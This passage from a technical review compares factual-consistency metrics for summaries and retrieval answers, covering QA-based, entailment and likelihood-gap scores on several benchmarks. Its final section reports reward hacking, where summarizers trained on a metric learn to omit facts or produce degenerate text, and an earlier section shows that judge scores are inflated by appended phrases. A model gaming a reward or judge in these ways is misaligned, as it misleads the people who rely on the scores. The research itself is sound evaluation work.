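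They compared the two metrics with a trivial exact-match check, which marks each noun, number, adjective or pronoun in a summary as wrong if it does not occur in the article. They also tested DAE, a trained entailment model that judges each grammatical link between words, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The table gives F1 for finding wrong spans, counting only spans that both QA-based metrics scored. The last row is an estimate from the share of wrong spans in each dataset.

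| Method | GD21, XSum | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Marking every span as wrong | about 0.18 | about 0.04 | about 0.44 |

Exact match located errors better than both QA-based metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval, on all three datasets, and only its lead over QAFactEval on GD21 could be due to chance. QuestEval did hardly better than marking everything as wrong. But both QA-based metrics were clearly better than exact match and DAE at judging whole summaries on GD21, so a correct verdict on a summary doesn't mean that the metric located the error.

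Exact match cannot detect intrinsic errors, but most errors on XSum are extrinsic.

About a quarter of unsupported tokens are outside names and noun phrases, and these scores leave them out. That share somewhat overstates what the QA-based metrics miss, because 43% to 47% of those tokens are prepositions and punctuation marks, and a wrong preposition often belongs to a phrase such as "in Manchester", whose noun the metric does test. Verbs, which make up another 24%, are a more serious gap.

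### Inherited errors

Kamoi and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to inherited errors, the false details that a generated question copies from the claim. In their main example, a collector describes an exhibition of 5,000 matchbox labels from a collection of 25,000. The summary reads: "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The quoted article doesn't mention 15 years. A QA-based metric might ask two questions:

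- "Since when have I been collecting labels?" has no answer in the article, so the metric correctly marks "the past 15 years" as wrong.
- "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" has no answer either, because nothing in the article has gone on for 15 years. The metric marks "matchbox labels" as wrong, although that part is right.

A better answering model makes this worse, because it is more likely to detect that the second question is based on a false detail. A better question generator doesn't help either, because it doesn't receive the article as input.

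The table shows how many of the questions about inconsistent summaries contained an inherited error.

| Metric and error | GD21, XSum | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, at least one extrinsic error | 19.2% | 9.1% | 44.8% |
| QuestEval, intrinsic errors only | 25.7% | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| QAFactEval, at least one extrinsic error | 39.1% | 11.1% | 93.1% |
| QAFactEval, intrinsic errors only | 48.9% | 34.2% | 6.0% |

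QAFactEval inherits more errors because its questions are longer, with an average of 21 tokens on CLIFF's XSum summaries compared with 14 for QuestEval.

Inherited errors had the clearest effect on CNN/DailyMail, where QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of correct spans when the question contained no inherited error and 65.4% when it contained an extrinsic one. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, where 93.1% of the questions inherited an extrinsic error, the two rates were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 63.8%. On GD21, QAFactEval accepted only 29.3% of correct spans even when the question had no inherited error. Something other than inherited errors must cause most of the false alarms on those two datasets.

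An inherited error can even make the verdict on a whole summary more accurate. Both matchbox questions score 0, so the summary gets 0 and the metric rejects it. If the second question had been "What have I been collecting?", it would have scored 1 and raised the inconsistent summary's average to 0.5. This helps explain why Fabbri and colleagues got their best results with long questions, which inherit the most errors.

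### Questions written by people

Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions themselves to test whether better questions would solve the problem. The questions covered 793 spans in 150 CLIFF summaries. For each span, they wrote the shortest question that still had one clear answer in the summary, the longest reasonable question, and usually one of medium length. In one summary, the government has given £3m to plans for a new hospital in Somerset. The shortest question for "a new hospital" was "What does the plan propose to build?", and the longest also mentioned the £3m and the government.

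They then used these questions in QAFactEval in place of the generated ones. It located errors about as well with short, medium or long questions as it had with those. Longer questions inherited more errors from the summary, and shorter ones were often too vague to have a single answer in the article, like the question about heavy rain, which fitted several counties.

Results improved only when Kamoi and colleagues chose each span's question knowing whether the span was correct, taking the highest-scoring question for a correct span and the lowest-scoring one for a wrong span. They conclude that most spans have a question of the right length, but that nobody can identify it without knowing where the errors are.

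The hindsight result is weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion. If each span had three questions with random scores, taking the highest score for correct spans and the lowest for wrong spans would still give an AUC of 0.95. Real questions about the same span get similar scores, so the effect is smaller in practice, but some of the improvement must come from this selection.

### What an inherited error would do to QUALS

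None of the studies in this section tests QUALS, and no other published study appears to test it on marked or planted errors. Its formula still gives some indication of how it would perform, because it counts the question's tokens as well as the answer's.

In the AirAsia example, the pair "Which airlines flight crashed?" and "AirAsia" scored −0.054. If the question had been "Which airline's flight 4U 9525 crashed?", the answer would still be right, but the pair would score far lower because the flight number would be very improbable given the article. The lower score would help QUALS reject the summary, but a user who looked for the error by checking which answers scored low would wrongly suspect "AirAsia".

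Individual token scores might locate the error better. QAGen was trained without unanswerable questions, so it would probably still give "AirAsia" a high probability after reading a question containing the false number. The low scores would then fall on the number. A metric that scores an unanswerable question as 0 doesn't show which token is wrong. However, correct rewording can also produce low-scoring tokens. The labels in CLIFF could be used to test directly whether low token scores mark errors.

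### Whether entailment is the better foundation

Kamoi and colleagues advise designers to build metrics on entailment instead of questions. They argue that when a question contains nearly the whole sentence, the question and its answer amount to a weak entailment test, and comparing answers only adds another step that can fail. If the scores for single spans are also unreliable, QA-based metrics lose the advantage of being easier to interpret.

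Their own results only partly support this. The DAE model they used was trained on human-labeled XSum summaries, and on CNN/DailyMail it was worse than exact match at locating errors. They did not test an ordinary entailment model, which gives one probability for a whole sentence and so cannot identify which words are wrong.

Combining QAFactEval with the entailment metric SummaC gave better verdicts on whole summaries than using either alone. When Fabbri and colleagues fitted each metric separately to the same labelled data, neither improved, so the gain came from the combination and not from the extra labels. The two metrics also fail on different summaries. QAFactEval was right about a summary on Paul Merson that the entailment metric got wrong, and the reverse was true for one on Twisted Sister.

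Questions can improve an entailment metric, but the benefit is uneven, with a gain of 5.2 points on the FactCC dataset and a loss of 2.2 on XSF. The case against QA-based metrics is much stronger when a user wants to know which words are wrong.

### Summaries that differ by one error

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers insert a single error into editors' CNN/DailyMail summaries while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "homegrown players" to "foreign players". This produced 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. Workers were told which type of error to insert in 693 of them and could choose any error in the other 196.

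Ma and colleagues tested twelve metrics, including token overlap (BLEU and ROUGE-2), BERTScore and three QA-based metrics. All twelve used the article as evidence. For the 693 pairs with a specified error, the table shows how often four of these metrics scored the altered summary lower than the original. The examples use the passage about the Ebola vaccine, which US regulators approved in 2019.

| Planted error | Example | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | QAFactEval | BARTScore |
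|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, intrinsic | regulators "produced" the vaccine | 51.7% | 81.0% | 79.3% | 96.6% |
| Verb, extrinsic | regulators "rejected" it | 63.2% | 88.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| Entity, intrinsic | the "COVID-19" vaccine | 65.6% | 80.5% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Entity, extrinsic | the "SARS" vaccine | 86.1% | 88.7% | 90.4% | 97.4% |
| Time or place, intrinsic | approved in 2014 | 51.2% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 85.4% |
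| Time or place, extrinsic | approved in 2016 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Unclear or wrong pronoun | "they" with nobody to refer to | 72.5% | 82.7% | 70.4% | 86.7% |

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore detect intrinsic errors less reliably than extrinsic ones in every category. BERTScore does better on BUMP than in tests that compare a false sentence with a true paraphrase, because the two versions of a BUMP summary have nearly the same wording. QAFactEval scores lowest on pronoun errors, which its noun-phrase questions may not test directly.

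The ranking changes when the metrics have to separate correct from altered summaries across different articles:

| Metric | Altered summary scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| BERTScore | 81.4% | 0.550 |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 0.620 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 0.559 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 0.532 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 0.642 |

An invented example shows how BARTScore can come first in one column and not in the other. Suppose the correct and altered summaries of one article score −1.0 and −1.2, and those of another score −2.0 and −2.2. The altered summary scores lower than the correct one for both articles. But the scores differ more between articles than between versions, so the second article's correct summary scores below the first article's altered one, and the AUC is only 0.75.

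Q² has the opposite pattern. Ties count as failures in the first column, and Q² probably produces many ties because its score stays the same if no question involves the altered word.

When workers could choose the error, some of their edits required background knowledge to detect. In one example, thieves had entered a building through a "communal" elevator shaft that several businesses used. Nine of the twelve metrics gave a lower score when a worker replaced the shaft with a staircase, but only four, including BERTScore, QuestEval and QAFactEval, did so when "communal" became "private".

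Some of BARTScore's 91.9% on BUMP may reflect the editing rather than the errors. BARTScore measures how predictable a summary is given the article, and almost any manual change to a published sentence could make it less predictable. BUMP contains no harmless edits, so it can't be used to test this.

### Planted errors and real ones

A program can plant errors more cheaply than people can. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, altered 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets, attempting up to three changes in each summary. Entity errors swapped names or pronouns. Other errors negated verbs or replaced adjectives with their opposites. These are the average scores on CNN/DailyMail, each on its own scale:

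| Metric | Unaltered summary | Up to three entity errors | Up to three other errors | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 14.33 | 13.82 | 14.38 | 5.85 |
| ROUGE-2 | 8.08 | 7.35 | 7.62 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 84.36 | 83.77 | 83.90 | 78.16 |
| FEQA | 37.56 | 25.12 | 35.63 | 0.58 |

FEQA, which generates questions about the summary's names and noun phrases, had its score fall by about a third of its range after entity errors but only a twentieth after other errors. BERTScore fell by less than a tenth of its range in both cases. ROUGE-1 rose slightly after the other errors.

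*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports a similar result using a newer model, GPT-4o, to plant the errors. GPT-4o replaced a few words in every sentence of the reference summaries, and BERTScore and ROUGE-L barely fell.

FEQA was sensitive to planted name swaps but not to real errors. Gabriel and colleagues also annotated 250 XSum summaries written by a language model. A metric's score should correlate negatively with the level of inconsistency; the correlation was 0.04 for FEQA and −0.17 for BERTScore. Swapped names are easy to plant and suit FEQA's questions, but the errors in actual summaries are more varied.

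In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) measured how well planted errors predict human judgments. They had three language models damage reference texts at levels from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (a severe fabrication). They ranked versions of seven metrics, including ROUGE and BERTScore but no QA-based metric, by how well the metrics tracked the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The correlation between the rankings reached 0.96 for answers to questions in Czech and Slovak. For English news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on the model that planted the errors and its prompt. The human ratings of those summaries measure coverage of important content, so they are an imperfect standard for consistency.

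### Corrections compared with harmless edits

BUMP lacks a control in which summaries are edited without changing their facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) started from inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. They also had a GPT-4 model change the summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences, or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

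The metrics tested were QuestEval, the entailment metric SummaC, three models trained to judge summaries (AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck), and GPT-4o-mini with written instructions. A sound metric's score should rise after a correction and stay level after a harmless edit. Only GPT-4o-mini's scores did both consistently. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. Scores from SummaC and the three trained models often rose at least as much when a source sentence was added as when an error was corrected.

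Averaging over sentences can produce this result without any flaw in the underlying model. If one of two sentences is false, the average is 0.5, and adding a third, correct sentence raises it to 0.67. But averaging doesn't explain why UniEval and MiniCheck often lowered their scores when a sentence was reworded with a negation but kept its meaning, as when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize".

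Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. SummaC and the three trained models scored this phrase alone more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding it or a similar phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's error. In one deliberately striking example, adding a sentence asserting that the summary was supported raised AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76.

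Another of their experiments tested more broadly whether the metrics rely on superficial features. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as ROUGE-2, shared names, the cosine similarity of sentences and the proportion of new words. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. Every metric had a lower AUC on the hard summaries, and the drops were especially sharp for QuestEval and SummaC. The experiment used token overlap and cosine similarity only as features, so it gives no separate results for them.

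A metric may do worse on hard summaries because it relies on the same features as the classifier, which are misleading in these cases. Or the drop may occur because these summaries are harder for any method, since they include correct summaries with heavy rewording and false ones that copy nearly everything. A change in score when phrases are added is better evidence that the metric responds to superficial features, because the added phrases contain no facts to check.

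When a source document contradicted well-known facts, GPT-4o-mini rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. When the document was accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but any judge with extensive knowledge could confuse truth with consistency.

### Answers with increasing numbers of errors

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions from Google searches and produced five versions of each reference answer, from a faithful paraphrase (A0) to one with most of its facts changed (A4). In an answer about US independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and A4 has the colonies breaking away from Spain.

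All the methods in the study compare an answer with a reference answer. RAGAS splits both texts into single statements and has a language model check which ones match, while a variant uses an entailment model instead. The remaining methods prompt a language model to grade the whole answer. The study doesn't include token overlap, embedding similarity or a QA-based metric, and it gives results by number of changes rather than type of error.

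| Method | Pearson correlation with error level | Kendall rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Statements checked by an entailment model | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that checking single statements is more reliable than asking a judge model. But the test favours that method, because RAGAS measures the share of matching statements and the levels A0 to A4 are built from the share of changed facts. A metric that checks only whether an answer is fully consistent should give A0 a 1 and every other version a 0. Those scores would all be correct, yet their Pearson correlation with the error level would be −0.71, within the range of the judges. The experiments also date from 2025 and used judge models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker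 than the best models now available.

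## Likelihood scores without questions, tested on answers from retrieved documents

QUALS scores question-answer pairs, but a language model can also score the claim directly. It computes the claim's likelihood once with the evidence as context and once without it. If the evidence supports the claim, the claim should be more probable with the evidence than without. For a claim y with N tokens, the score is

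gap(y) = (1/N) × Σ [log p(yₜ | evidence, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

The corresponding formula for QUALS, with M question-answer pairs, is

QUALS = (1/M) × Σ [LL_evidence(q, a) − LL_claim(q, a)]

The gap uses the claim's own tokens, so it needs no question generator or filter. Its baseline is an empty context, whereas QUALS uses the claim.

The baseline matters most for facts that the model already knows. The table shows a single token's scores under each baseline, using invented probabilities. In every row, the token has a probability of 0.98 when the claim is the context.

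| Detail in the claim | Probability with the evidence | Probability without it | Score, empty baseline | Score, claim as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, unknown to the model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | −0.09 |
| Supported, known to the model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Unmentioned, unknown to the model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.28 |
| Unmentioned, known to the model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.09 |
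| Contradicted, unknown to the model | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −3.89 |

Either baseline can cause errors on facts that the model can predict without the document. With an empty baseline, such a fact scores almost the same as an unmentioned one even when the document supports it, so the metric may reject it. With the claim as baseline, the metric may accept such a fact when the document doesn't mention it, because it scores as well as a supported one.

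### From CoCo to ConSens

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early version called CoCo. It hides only the relevant parts of the article, because a summarization model not trained on empty documents may give almost every token a probability near zero. CoCo then averages the drop in probability over the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs.

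In one example, the article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". "Monday" scores 0.63 and "Augusta" 0.41, but "American" scores only 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't mention it. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wang and colleagues labelled, the best version of CoCo had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.49 for QuestEval. On their XSum summaries, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.07.

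*CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) argues that hiding words in an article makes it unnatural text, which itself affects the probabilities. It therefore keeps the whole article and adds the claim to it for the second measurement. The probability of a supported word should change little, because the article already made the word probable, while an unsupported word should become much more probable. This baseline is the closest to the one in QUALS, which replaces the evidence with the claim instead of adding the claim to it.

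*Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these differences in a metric called FFLM and also tests each one separately. The table shows Pearson correlations between human ratings and scores from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA.

| Baseline | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | SummEval | FRANK, XSum | QAGS, XSum |
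|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Evidence plus the claim | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Both differences combined | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

On CNN/DailyMail, including the claim in the baseline works far better than leaving it out, while on XSum the two are about equal. One likely reason is that a model can copy a claim that is already in its context. Each token in the baseline then has a probability near 1 and a logarithm near 0, so subtracting the baseline changes the score little. The resulting score is close to the plain likelihood of the claim given the evidence, which BARTScore measures and which also does well on CNN/DailyMail.

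Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, adapted the idea to dialogue. Their metric, PMI-Faith, keeps the earlier conversation in both contexts:

PMI-Faith = log P(reply | evidence, conversation) − log P(reply | conversation)

On the BEGIN dialogue replies, it had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for token F1, 0.796 for BERTScore and 0.795 for Q². Without the conversation, its AUC fell to 0.861. In one example, a reply about the film *Home Alone* correctly says that it is a comedy. Q² generated the question "What is it called?" from the reply alone, with "comedy" as the expected answer. The answer found in the evidence was the film's title, so Q² wrongly rejected the reply.

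Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, applied the contrast to answers based on a supplied text. They leave out words such as "the" and words that already appear in the question, because the evidence hardly affects their probability. For each remaining word they calculate the perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability. If P_E is the average perplexity without the evidence and P_C the average with it, their formula simplifies to

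ConSens = (P_E − P_C) ÷ (P_E + P_C)

In the paper's example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. A context sentence about an American scientist who designs proteins lowers the average perplexity from 3,978 to 186, giving a score of 0.91. If the context instead describes an English footballer called David Baker, the score is −0.94. The sentence about proteins makes the answer's words much more likely but never says that Baker is a biochemist or a computational biologist, so the high score shows that the answer is strongly connected to the evidence, not necessarily that the evidence supports it.

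Vankov and colleagues ran three tests with a scoring model of only 1 billion parameters:

| Test | ConSens | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written with or without the source text | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Same answer, with or without the two key sentences in the source | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Same answer, with or without the right document among those retrieved | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

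The figures are AUC values. In the last two tests, the evidence changes but the answer stays the same, so differences in wording between answers cannot affect the result. A detector in normal use has to compare different answers, which is harder.

### A comparison with trained verifiers

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested the gap under those harder conditions, on single sentences in answers from retrieval systems. The test used three benchmarks:

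- **RAGTruth:** 600 summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data, in which people marked the unsupported passages.
- **TofuEval:** 884 summaries of meetings.
- **RAGBench:** 598 short answers to questions, most of them about medical research.

The scorers were six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the answers. Bouke kept all sentences about the same source document together in either the development or the test data.

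On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the scorer. Perplexity given the evidence, which uses the same likelihood without subtracting a baseline, had a lower AUC with every scorer, from 0.597 to 0.666.

The next table compares the gap from the largest scorer with the best version of each of five verifiers. ContextCite estimates how much each passage influences a sentence by removing random combinations of passages. The trained combination adds five other measures of how removing evidence affects the sentence, plus the sentence's perplexity and length, and weights them using labelled data.

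| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Trained combination | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The judge had the highest AUC on all three benchmarks, although it had only 14 billion parameters and was far weaker than the best judges now available. Adding the sensitivity measures did not improve the judge or the full-context version of MiniCheck on RAGTruth, but it improved the weaker verifiers by 0.03 to 0.07.

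The main argument for the gap is its cost. Bouke estimated the computation for each sentence in billions of operations:

| Method | Operations per sentence (billions) | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, smallest scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck with all the evidence | 717 | 0.831 |
| Trained combination, largest scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Prompted judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

With the smallest scorer, the gap needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. MiniCheck needs only 1.7 times as much computation as the gap with this scorer, and is much more accurate. With the largest scorer, the gap has an AUC of 0.745 but would need roughly 4,000 billion operations, over five times as many as MiniCheck. The gap is therefore most useful where no suitable trained verifier exists, for example in a language or field with little labelled data, although Bouke tested it only in English.

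Labelled data also make a large difference to methods that use a model's internal state. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a model that reads the evidence, question and answer once. Trained on 15,090 labelled answers, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 at identifying which RAGTruth answers contained unsupported content. Bouke's best AUC for whole answers without training was 0.814, on a smaller sample.

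### Single sentences and whole answers

That 0.814 comes from giving each answer the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. Using the average over the whole answer, as ConSens does, gave an AUC of 0.736. On TofuEval, the lowest sentence gave 0.697 and the average 0.608. On RAGBench, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A long answer with one false sentence can still have a good average, just as one false date can have little effect on a QA-based metric when it is averaged with ten correct answers.

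Sentence scores were also better for finding the unsupported sentence itself:

| Benchmark | Each sentence scored separately | Every sentence given its answer's average |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 |

Some advantage was inevitable, because an average gives all sentences in an answer the same score and so cannot rank them against each other.

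### Where the score fails

Bouke attributes the low AUC of 0.603 on RAGBench to memorization. If the scorer memorized the answer to a question in training, removing the evidence barely changes the answer's probability, so a supported sentence looks unsupported. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because MiniCheck, which doesn't compare likelihoods with and without the evidence, reached only 0.647. RAGBench also has the longest source texts, and Bouke's length limit cut off part of the text in 23% of cases. The question-and-answer format alone isn't the problem, because the trained combination reached 0.800 on the questions in RAGTruth.

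**The topic can make an unsupported sentence more probable.** Suppose a summary of the news report on Phyllis Schlafly adds that she died "after a long illness". The report doesn't mention an illness, but the phrase is far more likely after an obituary than after no text. Removing the report therefore lowers the phrase's probability, so the sentence appears to depend on the evidence. The David Baker example shows the same effect.

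**Duplicated or divided evidence can make a supported sentence look unsupported.** Bouke also removes one passage at a time to find the one a sentence depends on most. If two passages both give Schlafly's age, removing either one leaves the other, and the probability of "92" hardly falls. If one passage supports the first half of a sentence and another the second half, each removal affects only some of the tokens, so the average drop is small. Computing the gap avoids this problem because it removes all the evidence at once.

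Removing one passage at a time is still useful for showing a reader where to look. Three annotators checked the passage returned for each of 120 supported sentences and found that it fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

Earlier parts of an answer can also hide the evidence's support for later parts. If the first sentence of an answer gives a date from the evidence and the third repeats it, the model can predict the repetition from the first sentence, even without the evidence. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a detector that compares a model's internal representations with and without the retrieved documents. For each token, the detector estimates how much of the documents' influence came through earlier tokens of the answer and subtracts that part from the total change. A trained classifier then uses both the total change and the remainder.

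### Why subtracting one likelihood from another can help

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, give a mathematical reason for subtracting likelihoods. They score the same claim after two opposite introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". The evidence for the claim is

E(y) = log q(y | true) − log q(y | false)

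where q is the model's probability. Each log-likelihood equals the ideal value plus an error. A rare name or clumsy phrase may make the model underestimate the claim's probability in both cases. If both errors are −3, they cancel completely. If they are −3 and −2.5, an error of −0.5 remains.

Srey and colleagues turn E(y) into a probability that the claim is true and derive a limit on its calibration error. If the probability is well calibrated, 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are true. The limit assumes that the two errors have the same mean and variance, and that the overall share of true claims is known. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors and to the square root of 1 minus their correlation. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 0.35 for uncorrelated errors and 0.11 for errors with a correlation of 0.9. The proof does not establish whether real errors are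 this closely correlated, which has to be measured.

They tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with 12 pairs of models. Each likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.63, and their difference reached 0.69. A method that asks the model whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers did about as well. The contrast had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods, 0.115, but mainly because of Hindi and Thai, where its AUC was only about 0.58 and 0.60. Its probabilities were close to 50% for most claims, which gives good calibration on balanced data but does little to separate true claims from false ones.

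These tests provide no evidence with the claims, so they measure the model's stored knowledge rather than factual consistency. The principle of shared errors applies to other likelihood contrasts, but the benefit may differ in size.

### Implications for QUALS

The cancellation argument supports Nan and colleagues' view that subtraction corrects for badly worded question-answer pairs. But Srey and colleagues compare two introductions of nearly the same length and form. QUALS compares an article with a short summary, so its two likelihoods probably have less error in common.

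Bouke's results suggest that QUALS could use the score of the lowest-scoring pair, or the average of the lowest few, instead of the average over all pairs. This should help when a claim contains one error among many correct details. It could also make the metric more sensitive to a single strange question or correct paraphrase, so it would need testing.

None of these studies tests QUALS, so they cannot show whether generating questions works better than scoring the claim directly. They also don't establish which baseline is better. Bouke found that subtracting an empty baseline improved on the plain likelihood in RAGTruth, while Jia and colleagues found the empty baseline weak on CNN/DailyMail and got much better results with the claim in the context. The datasets, models and units of text all differed.

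The claim may be a more useful baseline when the model scores generated questions instead of the claim itself. A model that scores the claim with the claim as context can copy every token, so the baseline corrects for very little. A generated question contains some new wording that the model can't copy, so an awkward question still gets a low likelihood, which the subtraction can correct for.

One experiment could separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of using questions. It would score the same question-answer pairs separately with the evidence, the claim and an empty context, and score the claim itself with the evidence and with an empty context. Comparing the pairs' results when the baseline is the claim and when it is an empty context would show the effect of the baseline. Comparing the pairs' results with the claim's results, both with an empty context as the baseline, would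 show the effect of the questions. RAGTruth would suit this experiment because its marked passages would also show whether the low scores fall on the errors.

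## What happened when the metrics were used to train models

Training is a harder test of a metric than comparison with human labels. In a comparison, the texts are fixed, so failing to detect one kind of error lowers the metric's accuracy by a few points. In training, the model changes its texts to raise the score, so if some kind of bad summary scores well, the model can learn to write that kind more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. The simplest case is leaving out facts, since a summary can't get Phyllis Schlafly's age wrong if it doesn't mention it.

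### ConSeq, the method QUALS was built for

Nan and colleagues designed QUALS to choose examples for a training method called ConSeq (contrastive sequence-to-sequence learning). It starts from a BART-large summarizer that has already had ordinary training, which raises the probability of the reference summaries. ConSeq then works in four steps:

1. QUALS scores every reference summary in the training set, and the method keeps the top p%.
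2. The summarizer writes six summaries of each article by random sampling. The method takes the lowest-scoring of the six, then keeps the lowest p% of these across all articles.
3. Only articles that appear in both sets remain, so each has one good summary and one bad one.
4. Further training makes the good summaries more probable and the bad ones less probable.

The loss for an article x is

loss = −average of log p(s | x) over good summaries − average of log(1 − p(s | x)) over bad summaries

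The best values of p were 30 for XSum and 50 for CNN/DailyMail. That left 6,492 of 203,540 XSum articles (3.2%) and 48,809 of 287,112 CNN/DailyMail articles (17%). If the two selections were unrelated, about 9% and 25% would have remained. Articles with high-scoring references therefore tend to have high-scoring sampled summaries too. This may be because some articles are easier to summarize correctly, but the article itself may also shift the score, which the subtraction in QUALS was supposed to prevent.

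Nan and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that rewards a model directly for its own high-scoring samples. After a few hundred updates, the summaries were unintelligible, and QAGen could no longer generate meaningful questions from them. ConSeq is more stable because all its good examples were written by journalists and editors, so it never rewards the model for its own text. It also worked best with a single round of selection and training. This leaves little opportunity for reward hacking, but it also means that ConSeq's results provide little evidence of how well QUALS would work as a direct reward.

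### Results on automatic metrics

The table compares ordinary training with four versions of ConSeq on the test sets. All figures are percentages.

| Training | QAGS, XSum | FactCC, XSum | ROUGE-1, XSum | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | FactCC, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.8 | 23.6 | 45.2 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 44.2 |
| ConSeq with QUALS | 34.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 | 84.8 | 72.8 | 44.4 |
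| ConSeq with token F1 between answers | 32.8 | 22.8 | 44.5 | 85.0 | 70.5 | 44.2 |
| ConSeq with ROUGE | 28.5 | 23.8 | 44.6 | 79.3 | 63.5 | 41.2 |
| QUALS, good summaries only | 31.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 | 83.8 | 69.4 | 44.6 |

QAGS scores rose on both datasets, but QAGS isn't an independent check, because its question generator is closely related to the one in QUALS. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of a shared origin in reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. When one reward model was used to pick the best of several outputs, other reward models built on the same pretrained model rated the chosen outputs higher than those with different pretraining did.

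FactCC, the classifier trained on artificially altered sentences, is more independent, and its scores rose on CNN/DailyMail but fell on XSum. Nan and colleagues attribute the fall to FactCC itself, which accepts only 21.0% of the journalists' own XSum summaries and whose designers assumed that summaries mostly paraphrase single sentences or short passages. The acceptance rate is weak evidence for this, because Maynez and colleagues' annotators found only about 23% of a sample of those summaries fully supported. The share FactCC accepts is therefore roughly right, though it may be accepting the wrong summaries.

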